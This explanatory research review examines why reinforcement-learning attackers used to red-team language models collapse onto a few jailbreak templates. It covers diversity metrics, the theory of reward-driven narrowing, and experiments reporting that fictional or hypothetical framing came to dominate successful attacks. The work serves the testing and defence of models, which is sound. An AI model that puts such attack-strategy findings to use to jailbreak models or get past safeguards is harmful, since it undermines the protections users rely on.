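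The totals include only requests where the attacker produced at least two valid attacks both before and after training. Tava used eight attacks on each of 26 requests. An ADR of 1 means the average spread is unchanged, and 0.75 means the attacker has lost a quarter of it. Tava used 0.75 as the threshold for reduced diversity, which is a convention rather than a natural boundary.

ADR divides one sum by another, so requests with a large initial spread affect it more. If the distance falls from 0.40 to 0.20 on one request and stays at 0.10 on another, ADR is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. The average of the two separate ratios would be 0.75.

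ADR can miss collapse in two ways. An attacker that was already repetitive before training can keep an ADR of 1. Since ADR only compares attacks on the same request, an attacker that reuses the same eight templates for every request could also score well. Measuring distances between attacks on different requests should reveal this reuse, but those distances also depend on how much the requests differ in subject.

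### Embeddings mostly register the request

In October 2026, Song and colleagues measured how strongly the request affects embeddings. They had a language model combine each of 50 harmful requests with five strategies from one published list and nine from another, then compared the resulting attacks using two encoders. The table shows mean cosine similarity.

| Strategy list | Encoder | Same request, same strategy | Same request, different strategy | Different request, same strategy |
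|---|---|---|---|---|
| Déjà Vu | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.717 | 0.649 | 0.347 |
| Déjà Vu | text-embedding-3-large | 0.684 | 0.595 | 0.401 |
| PAP | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.705 | 0.607 | 0.392 |
| PAP | text-embedding-3-large | 0.682 | 0.553 | 0.388 |

In the first row, changing the strategy lowers the similarity by 0.068, while changing the request lowers it by 0.370, more than five times as much. That is the largest ratio of the four rows. In the last row, changing the request has only 2.3 times the effect of changing the strategy.

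ADR may therefore miss a complete collapse of strategy. Suppose an attacker starts with a different strategy for every attack on a request, which gives a mean distance of $1-0.649=0.351$ using the first row. If it then collapses completely onto one strategy but varies its wording as much as the examples in the experiment, the distance falls only to $1-0.717=0.283$. The ADR is then 0.81, which is still above the 0.75 threshold. The same calculation gives between 0.71 and 0.78 for the other rows. Tava used a different encoder, so these values don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a much lower ADR reflects more than a loss of strategies.

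### Removing the request from the embedding

The correction is to remove the part of each embedding that identifies the request before measuring distances. If a single direction $w$, with length 1, carried this information, the corrected embedding would be

$$v=\frac{e-(e\cdot w)\,w}{\lVert e-(e\cdot w)\,w\rVert}$$

The numerator removes the part of $e$ that lies along $w$, and the denominator scales what remains back to length 1.

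Suppose each attack's embedding has length 1, with a component of 0.8 for the request and 0.6 for the framing, and that different requests and different framings point in perpendicular directions. Two attacks with the same request but different framings have a cosine similarity of $0.8^2=0.64$, while two with different requests but the same framing have a similarity of only $0.6^2=0.36$, even though they use the same template. Removing the request components changes these similarities to 0 and 1, respectively, which makes the template reuse easy to see.

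Because real requests differ along many directions, Song and colleagues use LEACE, which finds a transformation after which no linear classifier can predict which request an attack belongs to. Beutel and colleagues had made a similar correction in 2024. On HarmBench, LEACE reduced the distance between attacks pooled across requests from 0.31 to 0.09 for an attacker called ADV-LLM, but only from 0.42 to 0.37 for TROJail. Much of ADV-LLM's apparent variety therefore came from the requests it had been given.

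Song and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear or more detailed information about the request may remain after the correction. The correction can also remove too much. If an attacker always uses fiction for one request and a translation task for another, the strategy also identifies the request, so the correction removes the difference in strategy along with the information about the request.

The risk grows with the number of requests, because LEACE can remove up to one fewer direction than there are requests. AdvBench has 520 requests, while the small encoder that Song and colleagues used for evaluation has only 384 dimensions, so the correction could in principle erase almost everything in that encoder's embeddings. The HarmBench results are somewhat easier to trust because that benchmark has only 159 requests.

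### Shares and entropy of labelled strategies

Another approach is to label each attack with a strategy and count the labels. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks with label $k$, out of $K$ possible labels, the normalized entropy is

$$H_{\text{norm}}=-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

The normalized entropy of the strategy labels is 0 when every attack has the same label and 1 when all labels are equally common. Because it is computed over strategies rather than tokens, rewording an attack should not affect it if the labels are accurate.

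Tava labeled each successful attack with whichever of seven short strategy descriptions had the closest embedding. These labels inherit some of the encoder's weaknesses, so they are not an independent check on ADR. Each attack also received only one label, even if it combined several strategies. Song and colleagues instead had a language model label every turn of a conversation with all the strategies that applied and quote the words that supported each label.

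Conversations with several labels create a further problem. Suppose every conversation uses strategies A and B equally. The overall shares are the same as if half of the conversations used only A and the other half only B, although the first attacker does the same thing every time. The Jensen–Shannon divergence separates these cases by subtracting the average entropy within conversations from the entropy of the overall shares:

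$$\mathrm{JSD}=H(\bar p)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i)$$

Here $H$ is the unnormalized entropy, $p_i$ gives the shares in conversation $i$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the $p_i$. The divergence is 0 for the first attacker and $\ln 2$ for the second. Song and colleagues base their strategy reward on this divergence.

### The effective number of templates

Entropy is hard to picture, so it is often more useful to convert the shares into a count. If $p_k$ is the share of attacks that use template $k$, the effective number of templates is

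$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

The denominator is the probability that two randomly chosen attacks use the same template. If $N$ templates are equally common, the effective number is $N$.

Suppose an attacker uses one template 85 percent of the time and fifteen others 1 percent each. The sum of squares is $0.85^2+15\times0.01^2=0.724$, so the effective number of templates is about 1.4, even though the attacker uses 16. Another common count, $e$ raised to the power of the entropy, puts more weight on rare templates and is about 2.3 here.

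Neither count should replace the full list of shares. A template that appears in 1 percent of attacks may trigger a serious failure that the dominant one never triggers. Small samples also make an attacker look less varied than it is. If an attacker used sixteen templates equally often, a sample of eight attacks would typically give an effective number of about six.

Tava reports the sum of squared shares for strategy families rather than templates. In one run, this sum fell from 0.400 to 0.277, so the effective number of families rose from 2.5 to 3.6. Over the same period, the mean distance between attacks with the same request and family fell from 0.208 to 0.130. The attacker spread its attacks more evenly over the families but became more repetitive within each one, and either measure alone would have shown only one of these changes.

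### Coverage and the limits of a fixed list

Coverage is the number of strategies on a list that appear at least once. It gives rare strategies full credit, but it depends heavily on the number of attacks. For $n$ independent attacks, the expected coverage is

$$\mathbb E[C_n]=\sum_{k}\big(1-(1-p_k)^n\big)$$

The attacker that uses one template 85 percent of the time would show about 2.4 templates in ten attacks, 10.5 in a hundred and 15.9 in five hundred, although its effective number of templates stays at 1.4. A fair comparison of template counts therefore needs the same number of attacks from each attacker. Song and colleagues shuffle each attacker's successful attacks 80 times and plot the average number of strategies seen after each additional success.

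The result also depends on how finely the list divides strategies. Song and colleagues train with seven broad strategies but evaluate with a list of 397. An attacker could use dozens of strategies from the longer list that all fall under one of the seven, so it would look varied when measured with the longer list and collapsed when measured with the shorter one.

More fundamentally, a fixed list can't identify a strategy that isn't on it. A new kind of attack gets the nearest existing label or none. Tava had an "Other" label for attacks whose similarity to every description was below 0.25, but no successful attack received it. The list may have been complete, but the cutoff was probably too low, because attacks that Tava's untrained attacker wrote for different requests had an average similarity of about 0.77 with the same encoder.

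He, Wang and colleagues avoid a fixed list by learning one from the attacks. A language model first explains how each successful prompt injection redirects the target, leaving out details of the task, and an encoder turns the explanation into a vector $\mathbf x$. An algorithm then learns a dictionary $\mathbf D$ of shared strategy vectors. To describe a new attack, it looks for a combination $\gamma$ of a few entries that reproduces its explanation:

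$$\min_{\gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert \mathbf x-\mathbf D\gamma\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\gamma\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes a poor match, and the second penalizes large weights, so most entries get a weight of zero. Finally, a language model rates how completely the chosen strategies explain the attack, and this rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the explainability score. A low score is a sign that the attack uses a strategy the dictionary doesn't yet contain.

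He, Wang and colleagues used this score to test two earlier attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They built dictionaries from all the successful attacks found up to successive points in training, then measured how well each dictionary explained a separate set of injections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against one target and 0.35 against another. PISmith's score stayed flat or gradually fell after the early dictionaries.

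The decline is a reason for caution, because finding more attacks can't reduce the number of strategies an attacker has already found. The score must also depend on how well the algorithm builds the dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the fit. The separate injections were also all of one type, so an attacker that discovered many unrelated strategies could still get a low score. A learned dictionary can grow as new attacks appear, but its entries still depend on what the language model identifies and how the algorithm groups it.

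## Why rewarding only success favours a few templates

In Tava's first study, three attackers rewarded only for success finished with an ADR of 0.61 to 0.63, having lost almost two fifths of their initial spread. The theoretical argument for expecting this kind of narrowing rests on four claims. First, a pass/fail objective does not reward variety. Second, training amplifies whatever the attacker already does most. Third, small differences in success rate determine which of several working templates the attacker favours. Fourth, noisy updates reinforce accidental features, such as an opening phrase, along with whatever made the attack succeed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

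### A flat objective

Suppose each attack either always works or never does. The pass/fail objective is then the total probability that the attacker gives to working attacks. An attacker that repeats one working attack forever gets the maximum score of 1, and so does an attacker that spreads its output evenly over a thousand of them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the set of best policies is therefore infinite and completely flat, so the reward gives training no reason to prefer one to another. (Dymetman writes about models that learn from automatic checks of their answers, but the mathematics is the same.)

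One of these policies is a natural choice. Take the attacker as it was before training, throw out every attack that fails, and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Dymetman calls the result the filtered model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of attack $y$, and $S$ is the total starting probability of all working attacks, then

$$p_*(y)=\begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/S & \text{if } y \text{ works}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

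The filtered model always succeeds and keeps the starting attacker's proportions among working attacks. If the starting attacker wrote working attack A twice as often as working attack B, the filtered model does too. Of all policies that always succeed, it is the closest to the starting attacker in KL divergence.

In theory, a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ leads to this policy. The best policy under the penalty is

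$$\pi_\beta(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

With a pass/fail reward, the exponential multiplies the probability of every working attack by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before normalization. Lowering $\beta$ makes failures rarer but doesn't change the relative proportions of working attacks. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model. An attacker that starts with a 10 percent success rate would reach 90 percent at a $\beta$ of about 0.23.

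The preference for the filtered model can be very weak, though. Dymetman gives an example of five possible attacks with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three work, so the filtered model uses them with probabilities 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Its KL divergence from the starting attacker is 0.69, compared with 2.30 for a policy that always writes the first attack. At a $\beta$ of 0.005, this difference changes the training objective by 0.008, less than the gain in average reward from one extra success in a hundred attempts.

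Dymetman then compares two imperfect policies. One succeeds 93 percent of the time and nearly matches the filtered model's proportions. The other succeeds 98 percent of the time but uses the third attack in 88 percent of its attempts. The varied policy scores higher under a strong penalty and the repetitive one under a weak penalty. The probabilities in the example imply that the ranking switches at a $\beta$ of about 0.064.

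This comparison matters if the attacker can't reach the filtered model. A language model can repeat a single attack by learning which token comes next at each step, but to match the filtered model it must get the probabilities right wherever two working attacks diverge, even if what makes an attack fail comes much later in the text. If no setting of its weights does this, a weak penalty favours whichever reachable policy succeeds most often. Dymetman argues that such policies tend to be highly concentrated.

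As an example, suppose a tiny model writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence succeeds if its first and last digits match, so 9 of the 27 possible sequences succeed. The model chooses the last digit based only on the middle one, so it cannot represent the filtered model. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on 000, 111 and 222. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six successful sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

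The model's limited memory can explain why it dropped those six sequences, but not why it went from three to one. A model of this kind can mix 000, 111 and 222 and still succeed every time. That mix has a lower KL penalty than 000 alone, so it would have scored higher under the same objective. The last step of the collapse must therefore come from the path training took. Dymetman found more evidence of this in a version without the memory limit, which could represent the filtered model exactly but still collapsed when trained from the starting model with a weak penalty. Starting from the solution for a stronger penalty reduced the collapse substantially.

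Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee, and it probably applies less to templates than to exact texts. A large language model can easily represent a mix of ten templates by giving suitable probabilities to ten openings. The flat objective allows an attacker to collapse onto a few templates, but some other factor has to cause the collapse.

### The most common template grows fastest

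Part of the push comes from the policy gradient itself. Suppose the attacker chooses among templates, and that template $k$ has a score $z_k$ and a success rate $p_k$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad J=\sum_k\pi_k p_k=\bar p$$

Here $\bar p$ is the attacker's average success rate, which is also the objective. Its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=\pi_k\,(p_k-\bar p)$$

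Each score moves in proportion to the template's probability times its advantage over the average. If two templates succeed equally often, but the attacker uses one in 3 percent of attacks and the other in 1 percent, the first score rises three times as fast. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express the same result as a change in the odds between two outcomes:

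$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j}=\pi_i(p_i-\bar p)-\pi_j(p_j-\bar p)$$

When two templates are equally good and do better than average, the right-hand side is positive whenever $i$ is the more common one, so its lead grows faster as it gets larger.

The effect can be large. Suppose both templates always work, everything else fails, and the failures count as a single third option. The attacker starts by using the first template in 3 percent of attacks and the second in 1 percent. By the time it succeeds 90 percent of the time, it uses the first in 87 percent and the second in 3 percent, so the odds between them have grown from 3:1 to about 29:1. (These figures follow because the sum of the three scores and the quantity $e^{-z_1}-e^{-z_2}$ both stay constant during training.) GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast this happens but not the result.

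Sinha and colleagues overstate the result when they call collapse inevitable under such an objective. The pressure towards a template depends on how far its success rate is above the average, so it weakens as the average approaches 100 percent. In this example, the second template would still make up a few percent of attacks after training had almost stopped. The result also doesn't show that KL penalties are useless. Sinha and colleagues state that it holds with KL regularization provided that the objective remains expected reward, but a KL penalty changes the objective.

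The calculation also depends on the type of update. Natural policy gradient methods correct for the way the softmax turns scores into probabilities, so in this simple setting they would leave the odds between two equally successful templates unchanged. A language model has no separate score for each template, so neither calculation describes it exactly.

An attacker hardly ever writes exactly the same text twice, so one success can strengthen a whole template only if making that attack more probable also makes similar attacks more probable. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this effect for maths. Using correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they checked whether a step in weight space that makes one solution more probable would also make others more probable. Solutions to the same problem reinforced each other much more when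 they used the same method. Those that used different methods had little effect on each other or a negative one. Attacks that share a template plausibly behave the same way, though the paper didn't measure this for attacks.

The equations so far describe the average update, but real updates use only a few samples, which makes the imbalance worse. In a group of sixteen attacks, a template with a 3 percent share appears at least once 39 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent share only 15 percent of the time. A template that doesn't appear gets no reinforcement, so its share falls when others are reinforced.

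Chance can therefore make one output dominate even when none is more likely at the start. In a small simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) trained a softmax over a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. When all outputs started with equal probability, GRPO amplified whichever correct one had appeared most often in the early samples and collapsed onto it. An attacker may settle on a template in the same way, because it found that template first.

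Lochab and colleagues argue that an output can't recover once its probability falls far below one over the group size. This overstates the problem for an attacker, because the same template can appear in attacks on many requests. With 96 requests and sixteen attacks on each, a template with a 0.1 percent share appears about 1.5 times a round. The bigger obstacle is that its successes get a smaller advantage as the attacker improves. A lone success in a group of sixteen gets an advantage of +3.87, but if twelve of the sixteen succeed, each success gets only +0.58.

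### Small differences in success rate

Once attacks work only some of the time, the objective is no longer flat across templates, because their success rates can differ. If one template succeeds 51 percent of the time and another 50 percent, always using the first gives the highest expected score.

A KL penalty limits this concentration. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula for the best penalized policy as Dymetman, for rewards of any kind. Applied to two templates, it gives

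$$\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^*_j}=\frac{\pi_{0,i}}{\pi_{0,j}}\;e^{(p_i-p_j)/\beta}$$

Late in training, Tava found a gap of roughly ten percentage points in success rate between attacks with the most common opening and the rest. A ten-point edge multiplies the odds by 2.7 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, by about 150 at 0.02, and by about $5\times10^8$ at 0.005. A modest difference in success rate can thus lead to almost total concentration if the penalty is weak.

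*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue the opposite, that a model trained with a KL penalty cannot collapse. Its reason is that the exponential is never zero, so the best policy gives some probability to everything the starting model could do. This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. If two templates start out equally common and the odds between them grow to $5\times10^8$, a tester would have to read about half a billion attacks to find one example of the weaker template. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward gap between the two best strategies is large enough relative to $\beta$, even the best penalized policy puts nearly all of its probability on one strategy.

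However, the $\beta$ in this formula is on a different scale from the penalty weight in GRPO code, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. In a group where 10 percent of attacks succeed, the standard deviation is 0.3, so each success counts more than three times as much relative to the penalty.

The penalty can also take a different form. The code in Tava's studies differentiates its per-token estimate of the divergence directly. For freshly sampled attacks, the average gradient at each token is that of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, the divergence with the two models swapped. This version penalizes an attacker much more heavily for abandoning something the starting model often did. Suppose two templates start out equally common, and the attacker chooses between them with a single token. With a weight of 0.005 and a ten-point edge, the optimal odds are about 40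 to 1, rather than 500 million to 1, before any division by the standard deviation. The attacker would still strongly prefer one template, but a tester would see both.

Training may also stop long before it reaches the best policy, and until then a template's initial frequency can matter more than a small advantage in success rate, so the template that takes over isn't necessarily the best one. Suppose the attacker succeeds 4 percent of the time overall. It uses one template in 3 percent of attacks, with a 50 percent success rate, and another in 1 percent of attacks, with a 60 percent success rate. By the softmax formula, the first template's score rises at a rate of $0.03\times0.46$ and the second's at $0.01\times0.56$, so the weaker template gains about 2.5 times as fast. Exact training would eventually reverse this, because the weaker template stops gaining once the average success rate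 reaches 50 percent. But a template with a 1 percent share would then catch up very slowly, and a short run could easily end first.

### Accidental features

GRPO also gives every part of a message the same credit, so the opening gets as much as the sentence that made the attack work. Credit for choices that make no difference still cancels out on average, but an opening that has no effect on the target can become more common in at least two ways.

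First, a useless phrase can spread because it often appears alongside something that works. Suppose 10 percent of attacks use a fictional framing and succeed 40 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 5 percent of the time. The attacker starts half of its fictional attacks with a certain phrase, but only a tenth of the others. Although the phrase has no effect on the target, attacks that start with it succeed 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the rest, so training makes the phrase more common.

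The attacker is more likely to write fiction after that phrase, so this isn't strictly a mistake, and the cancellation argument doesn't apply. But the attacker could just as well have learned to write fiction after any opening. Instead, the phrase and the fictional framing can spread together and become a template.

The second way a few templates can take over is by chance. A lucky success can make that attack's opening more common. Later updates are as likely to lower the opening's share as to raise it, so the share drifts randomly. But it can linger near zero or 100 percent, because an attacker that nearly always starts the same way produces few examples of other openings for training to reinforce.

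This is the least tested of the four claims. The most common opening in Tava's runs might help attacks succeed, or it might only accompany better attacks. Researchers could test this directly by swapping the openings of finished attacks, leaving the rest unchanged, and sending them to the target again. If the success rates stayed the same, the opening would have spread by association or chance.

### Lost coverage in reasoning models

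Models trained on maths and code with pass/fail checks also tend to produce less varied answers. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, which is the equivalent of ASR@k and gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Dymetman describes growing evidence that training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for large $k$, sometimes below its value before training.

Lochab and colleagues kept the total credit for correct answers the same but shifted it towards those the model gave less often. This improved pass@k across three models and five maths benchmarks, by as much as ten percentage points at 64 attempts on the 2024 AIME competition. The improvement is some evidence that GRPO loses coverage partly by favouring answers that are already common.

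Lochab and colleagues review another explanation, in which token entropy falls because the tokens with the highest advantages tend to be those the model already favours. Plyusov and colleagues attribute the strongest concentration to easy prompts, where the model usually succeeds. If that also holds for attackers, large weights on rare successes can't be the main reason for narrowing.

A pass/fail reward doesn't always reduce coverage, however. Aphale and Liu measured pass@10 before and after GRPO, using 128 attempts per problem. Under the same kind of pass/fail reward, pass@10 fell by 1.7 to 14.8 points for all five copies of their Qwen coding model but rose by 0.3 to 2.4 points for all four copies of their DeepSeek model. They attribute the difference to the DeepSeek model's higher starting success rate, which kept both passes and failures in most of its groups.

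Entropy alone predicts these results poorly. Among the Qwen copies, those with lower entropy before GRPO did worse after it. But the most heavily fine-tuned DeepSeek copy started with lower entropy than the least fine-tuned Qwen copy (0.185 vs. 0.227 nats), and its pass@10 rose by 2.1 points while the Qwen copy's fell by 6.7. Entropies from different model families are only loosely comparable, but low entropy doesn't guarantee a loss of coverage.

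Huang and colleagues report a more dramatic failure, in which accuracy rose at first and then dropped abruptly. They trained models from two families with GRPO and four variants, two of which penalise moving away from a reference model. They argue that performance eventually has to collapse because training concentrates the model on one strategy, while solving a wide range of problems requires several.

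This explanation may not apply to attackers, because one template can work on many requests, while no single method solves every maths problem. By the end of all three runs in Tava's second study, the attacker succeeded on all 26 test requests within eight attempts, even though its attacks had become less varied. ASR@k can therefore reach 100 percent while the attacker is losing templates, so stable or rising coverage doesn't rule out mode collapse.

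### Collapse without pass/fail rewards

Attackers trained on graded scores often become repetitive too, so pass/fail rewards are not necessary for collapse. This happened to the attackers of Perez and colleagues and Beutel and colleagues, and Kwon and colleagues found an even clearer case. They used PPO to train an attacker that wrote single-message attacks and was rewarded with a toxicity score between 0 and 1. It succeeded in 91.7 percent of 1,024 attempts, but those roughly 940 successes fell into only about three distinct groups. Prompting a model with examples produced about 26 successes, in 21 groups.

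Poor credit assignment across turns can't explain this collapse either, because there was only one turn. The measured collapse is probably worse than it would be for attackers that receive a list of requests, because this attacker got the same instruction every time and so could collapse onto a few topics as well as a few templates.

In theory, graded rewards can favour collapse even more than pass/fail rewards do. If one attack has the highest score and there is no penalty, the best policy is to repeat that attack every time, whereas under a pass/fail reward several attacks can tie for best. In practice the difference is smaller, because when the target's replies are random, an attack's average pass/fail reward is its probability of success, and few attacks have exactly the same probability.

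The softmax result doesn't depend on a pass/fail reward either. Sinha and colleagues tested it on a grid with four equally good regions and several levels of reward. GRPO put most of its probability on one of these regions, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

Graded scores can also lead attackers to settle on failed attacks that a pass/fail reward would not reward. The classifier that Kwon and colleagues used scored gibberish at around 0.2 to 0.3. When they left the reward unconstrained, two methods meant to match a whole distribution of attacks settled on gibberish and found no successful attacks. A pass/fail reward with a threshold of 0.5 would have scored that gibberish at zero, though it might also have left the attacker with no signal.

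A pass/fail reward could still make collapse faster or more arbitrary. When early successes are rare, a few lucky attacks determine which templates are reinforced first, and partial credit might have kept others in use. Testing this would require training the same attacker against the same target several times with each kind of reward, then comparing the variety of attacks at equal success rates.

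## Experiments that trace the narrowing of attackers

In theory, an attacker could narrow for several reasons, and training runs are needed to find out which of them matter. The most direct evidence comes from Tava's two studies. Tava measured how much attacks narrowed under a pass/fail reward in the first study and looked for the cause in the second.

### Three runs with the same reward

The target trained alongside the attacker in all three runs of the first study. But the judge scored the test attacks against the original, untrained target, so a rising success rate meant the attacker had improved.

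Before training, Tava set a rule for calling an attacker narrowed. The attacker's ADR and the whole 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 0.75, and its single-attempt success rate had to be at least ten percentage points above the starting level. The rule also excluded attackers that wrote many invalid attacks, as well as targets that had started refusing harmless requests.

| Run | ADR after 8 updates | ADR after 16 | ADR after 24 | ASR@1 before training | ASR@1 after 24 updates |
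|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% | 77% |

All three runs first met the rule at the check after 24 updates. Run 1 came close after 16 updates, when the upper end of its interval was 0.754.

In two runs, the attacks became more varied before they narrowed. ADR reached 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In run 2 it reached 1.66 after the second update. The early attackers may have been trying new approaches, or noisy updates may have made their writing erratic. A tester who stopped run 1 after eight updates would have seen a 42 percent success rate and no sign of narrowing.

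The standard deviation of ADR between runs fell from 0.30 over the first two updates to 0.03 over the last four, so the eventual narrowing looks far more systematic than the early rise.

At the end of each run, attacks were less varied than before training on at least 22 of the 25 requests that allowed a comparison. The share of near-duplicates rose from under 5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent, so even then most attacks were not near-copies of others.

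Their strategies also changed. Across the three runs, fictional or hypothetical framing grew from 14 percent of successful attacks in the first three rounds to 63 percent in the last three. Requests to put the content in another format, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53 to 16 percent. But some runs narrowed more than others. In the last round, hypothetical framing made up 79 percent of successes in run 1 and only 32 percent in run 3, where three other strategies each made up between 17 and 30 percent. The two attackers had almost the same ADR, so ADR alone would not have revealed this difference.

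The timing of the final checks makes the result look a little more certain than it is. Tava decided to stop, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. ADR can rebound, as it did in run 1 when it rose from 0.66 at update 16 to 0.83 at update 18. The final checks used newly sampled attacks, but between 47 and 74 percent of the texts matched those from the previous test. Still, the choice of stopping point is unlikely to explain a loss of almost two fifths in every run.

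Within runs, ADR fell as success rose, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But ADR was about as strongly correlated with the number of updates, so these correlations don't show that success caused the narrowing.

### Six possible causes

Tava's second study compared the frozen-target and half-rate runs with a standard run that repeated the first study's set-up. All three attackers had the same starting model, random seed and training requests.

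| | Standard | Frozen target | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Successful test attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful test attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava planned the ADR comparisons up to update 12 and extended the runs to update 24 after seeing those results. The later comparisons are therefore exploratory, as are most of the tests of individual causes.

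The study considers six candidates, each with a prediction that should hold if it were the main cause.

| Candidate | How it could narrow the attacks | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Target training | The target learns to refuse some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Less narrowing against a frozen target |
| Success edge | Some kinds of attack work better against this target and judge | Attacks similar to earlier successes succeed more often, even against a frozen target |
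| Reward reinforcement | Updates make successful attacks more probable | Successes are less varied than attacks in general, and strategies that are overrepresented among them gain share |
| Cap on training data | The random selection of 512 attacks favours some kinds | The selected attacks are less varied than the full set |
| Update size | A few huge updates push the attacker into a narrow range | A lower learning rate prevents narrowing |
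| Measurement | ADR falls for some other reason, such as longer attacks | ADR stays near 1 after a correction for length |

### Training the target

The attacker trained against a frozen target narrowed before the standard attacker did and ended with about the same ADR, so narrowing doesn't require the target to be trained too. If target training were the main cause, freezing the target should have reduced the narrowing.

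Tava also looked for an effect immediately after target updates. It matched each training attack to the most similar attack on the same request in the previous round and checked whether that earlier attack had succeeded. Attacks whose closest match had succeeded had a higher success rate. If the target were learning to block old attacks, this advantage should have shrunk just after a target update. In the standard run, the advantage was 14.1 percentage points after target updates and 12.7 points at other times. The uncertainty is small enough to rule out a drop of more than about three points in that run.

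However, the target training was weak. Each update took about 12 optimizer steps on at most 96 examples. The target learned to prefer the desired reply on nearly all the examples, yet the attacker still succeeded in 57 to 65 percent of training attacks at the end of the standard run. A target that blocked old attacks more effectively might narrow the attacker's range of attacks or force it to vary them.

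Tava concludes that target training delayed the narrowing by about six updates, but even this is uncertain. The standard run and the three runs of the first study used the same set-up, so they roughly show how much ADR varies by chance. If that variation is normally distributed, the 95 percent prediction interval for another such run is 0.44 to 1.08 after 12 updates and 0.47 to 0.74 after 24. The frozen-target and half-rate results are inside both intervals. At update 12, the frozen-target run was three standard deviations below the average of those four runs, but a standard deviation calculated from only four runs is very uncertain.

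All six attackers ended with an ADR between 0.52 and 0.71, whether or not the target was learning. This shared result is much better supported than the differences between them.

### Update size and the cap on training data

Updates in the half-rate run stayed small, so it tests whether huge updates cause narrowing. Its attacker still lost about 30 percent of its initial spread. In the frozen-target run, very large early updates might have sped up the narrowing at first, but the attacker kept narrowing from update 3 to update 12, after those large updates had ended.

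Smaller steps may slow narrowing mainly by slowing learning. The half-rate attacker had an ADR of 0.995 after 12 updates, but by then it had learned much less than the others. At checkpoints where 50 to 60 percent of test attacks succeeded, its average ADR was 0.71, compared with 0.87 in the standard run, though only one to four checkpoints per run fall in this range.

The cap on training data had almost no effect. In each round, between about 1,170 and 1,490 attacks had a nonzero advantage, and the ones selected for training were 98 to 101 percent as varied as all valid attacks on the same requests. Tava rules out the cap as a cause of the narrowing, which is reasonable because random selection does not systematically favor one kind of attack.

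### Attack length and other measures

Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and all three attackers wrote longer attacks as they trained. The average length rose from 221 characters to 311 in the standard run, to 418 against the frozen target and to 367 with half the learning rate. Tava therefore recalculated ADR by comparing pairs of attacks within the same length range.

| Run | ADR after 24 updates | Length-adjusted ADR (95% interval) |
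|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.552 | 0.68 (0.54–0.83) |
| Frozen target | 0.519 | 0.57 (0.50–0.66) |
| Half learning rate | 0.705 | 0.84 (0.70–0.96) |

At face value, length accounts for 11 percent of the fall against the frozen target, about 30 percent in the standard run and almost half in the run with half the learning rate. In the first study, the same kind of adjustment raised the final values from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. All three intervals then extended above 0.75, so the runs would not have met the rule for narrowing on the adjusted measure, but the intervals were still well below 1.

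The adjustment for length could be too small, because the longest range has no upper limit and contains most of the later attacks, which still differ in length. It could also be too large. If a template is itself a long scenario, correcting for length would remove some of the narrowing that ADR is meant to detect.

Longer attacks don't seem to explain the change in strategy. In the first study, late attacks with hypothetical framing averaged 383 characters, close to the 370 for format changes. The share of hypothetical framing also rose within each of the three length ranges, from 11–16 percent to 62–70 percent.

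The overlap of three-word sequences showed no narrowing, but this measure barely detects repeated openings or paraphrases. The average distance between attacks on the same request started at 0.95 and stayed between 98 and 104 percent of that value in every run.

The most common four-word opening appeared in 80 to 92 percent of training attacks in the last four rounds against the frozen target, up from 26 percent in the first round. The share ended at 83 to 88 percent in the standard run and 62 to 77 percent at half the learning rate. Counting openings doesn't require an encoder, so these counts are the best evidence that the narrowing is not just an artifact of the embeddings.

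Attacks on different requests also became more alike, which fits the spread of one template. But the frozen-target attacker alternated between hypothetical framing and changes of format, so a shared opening doesn't mean a single strategy.

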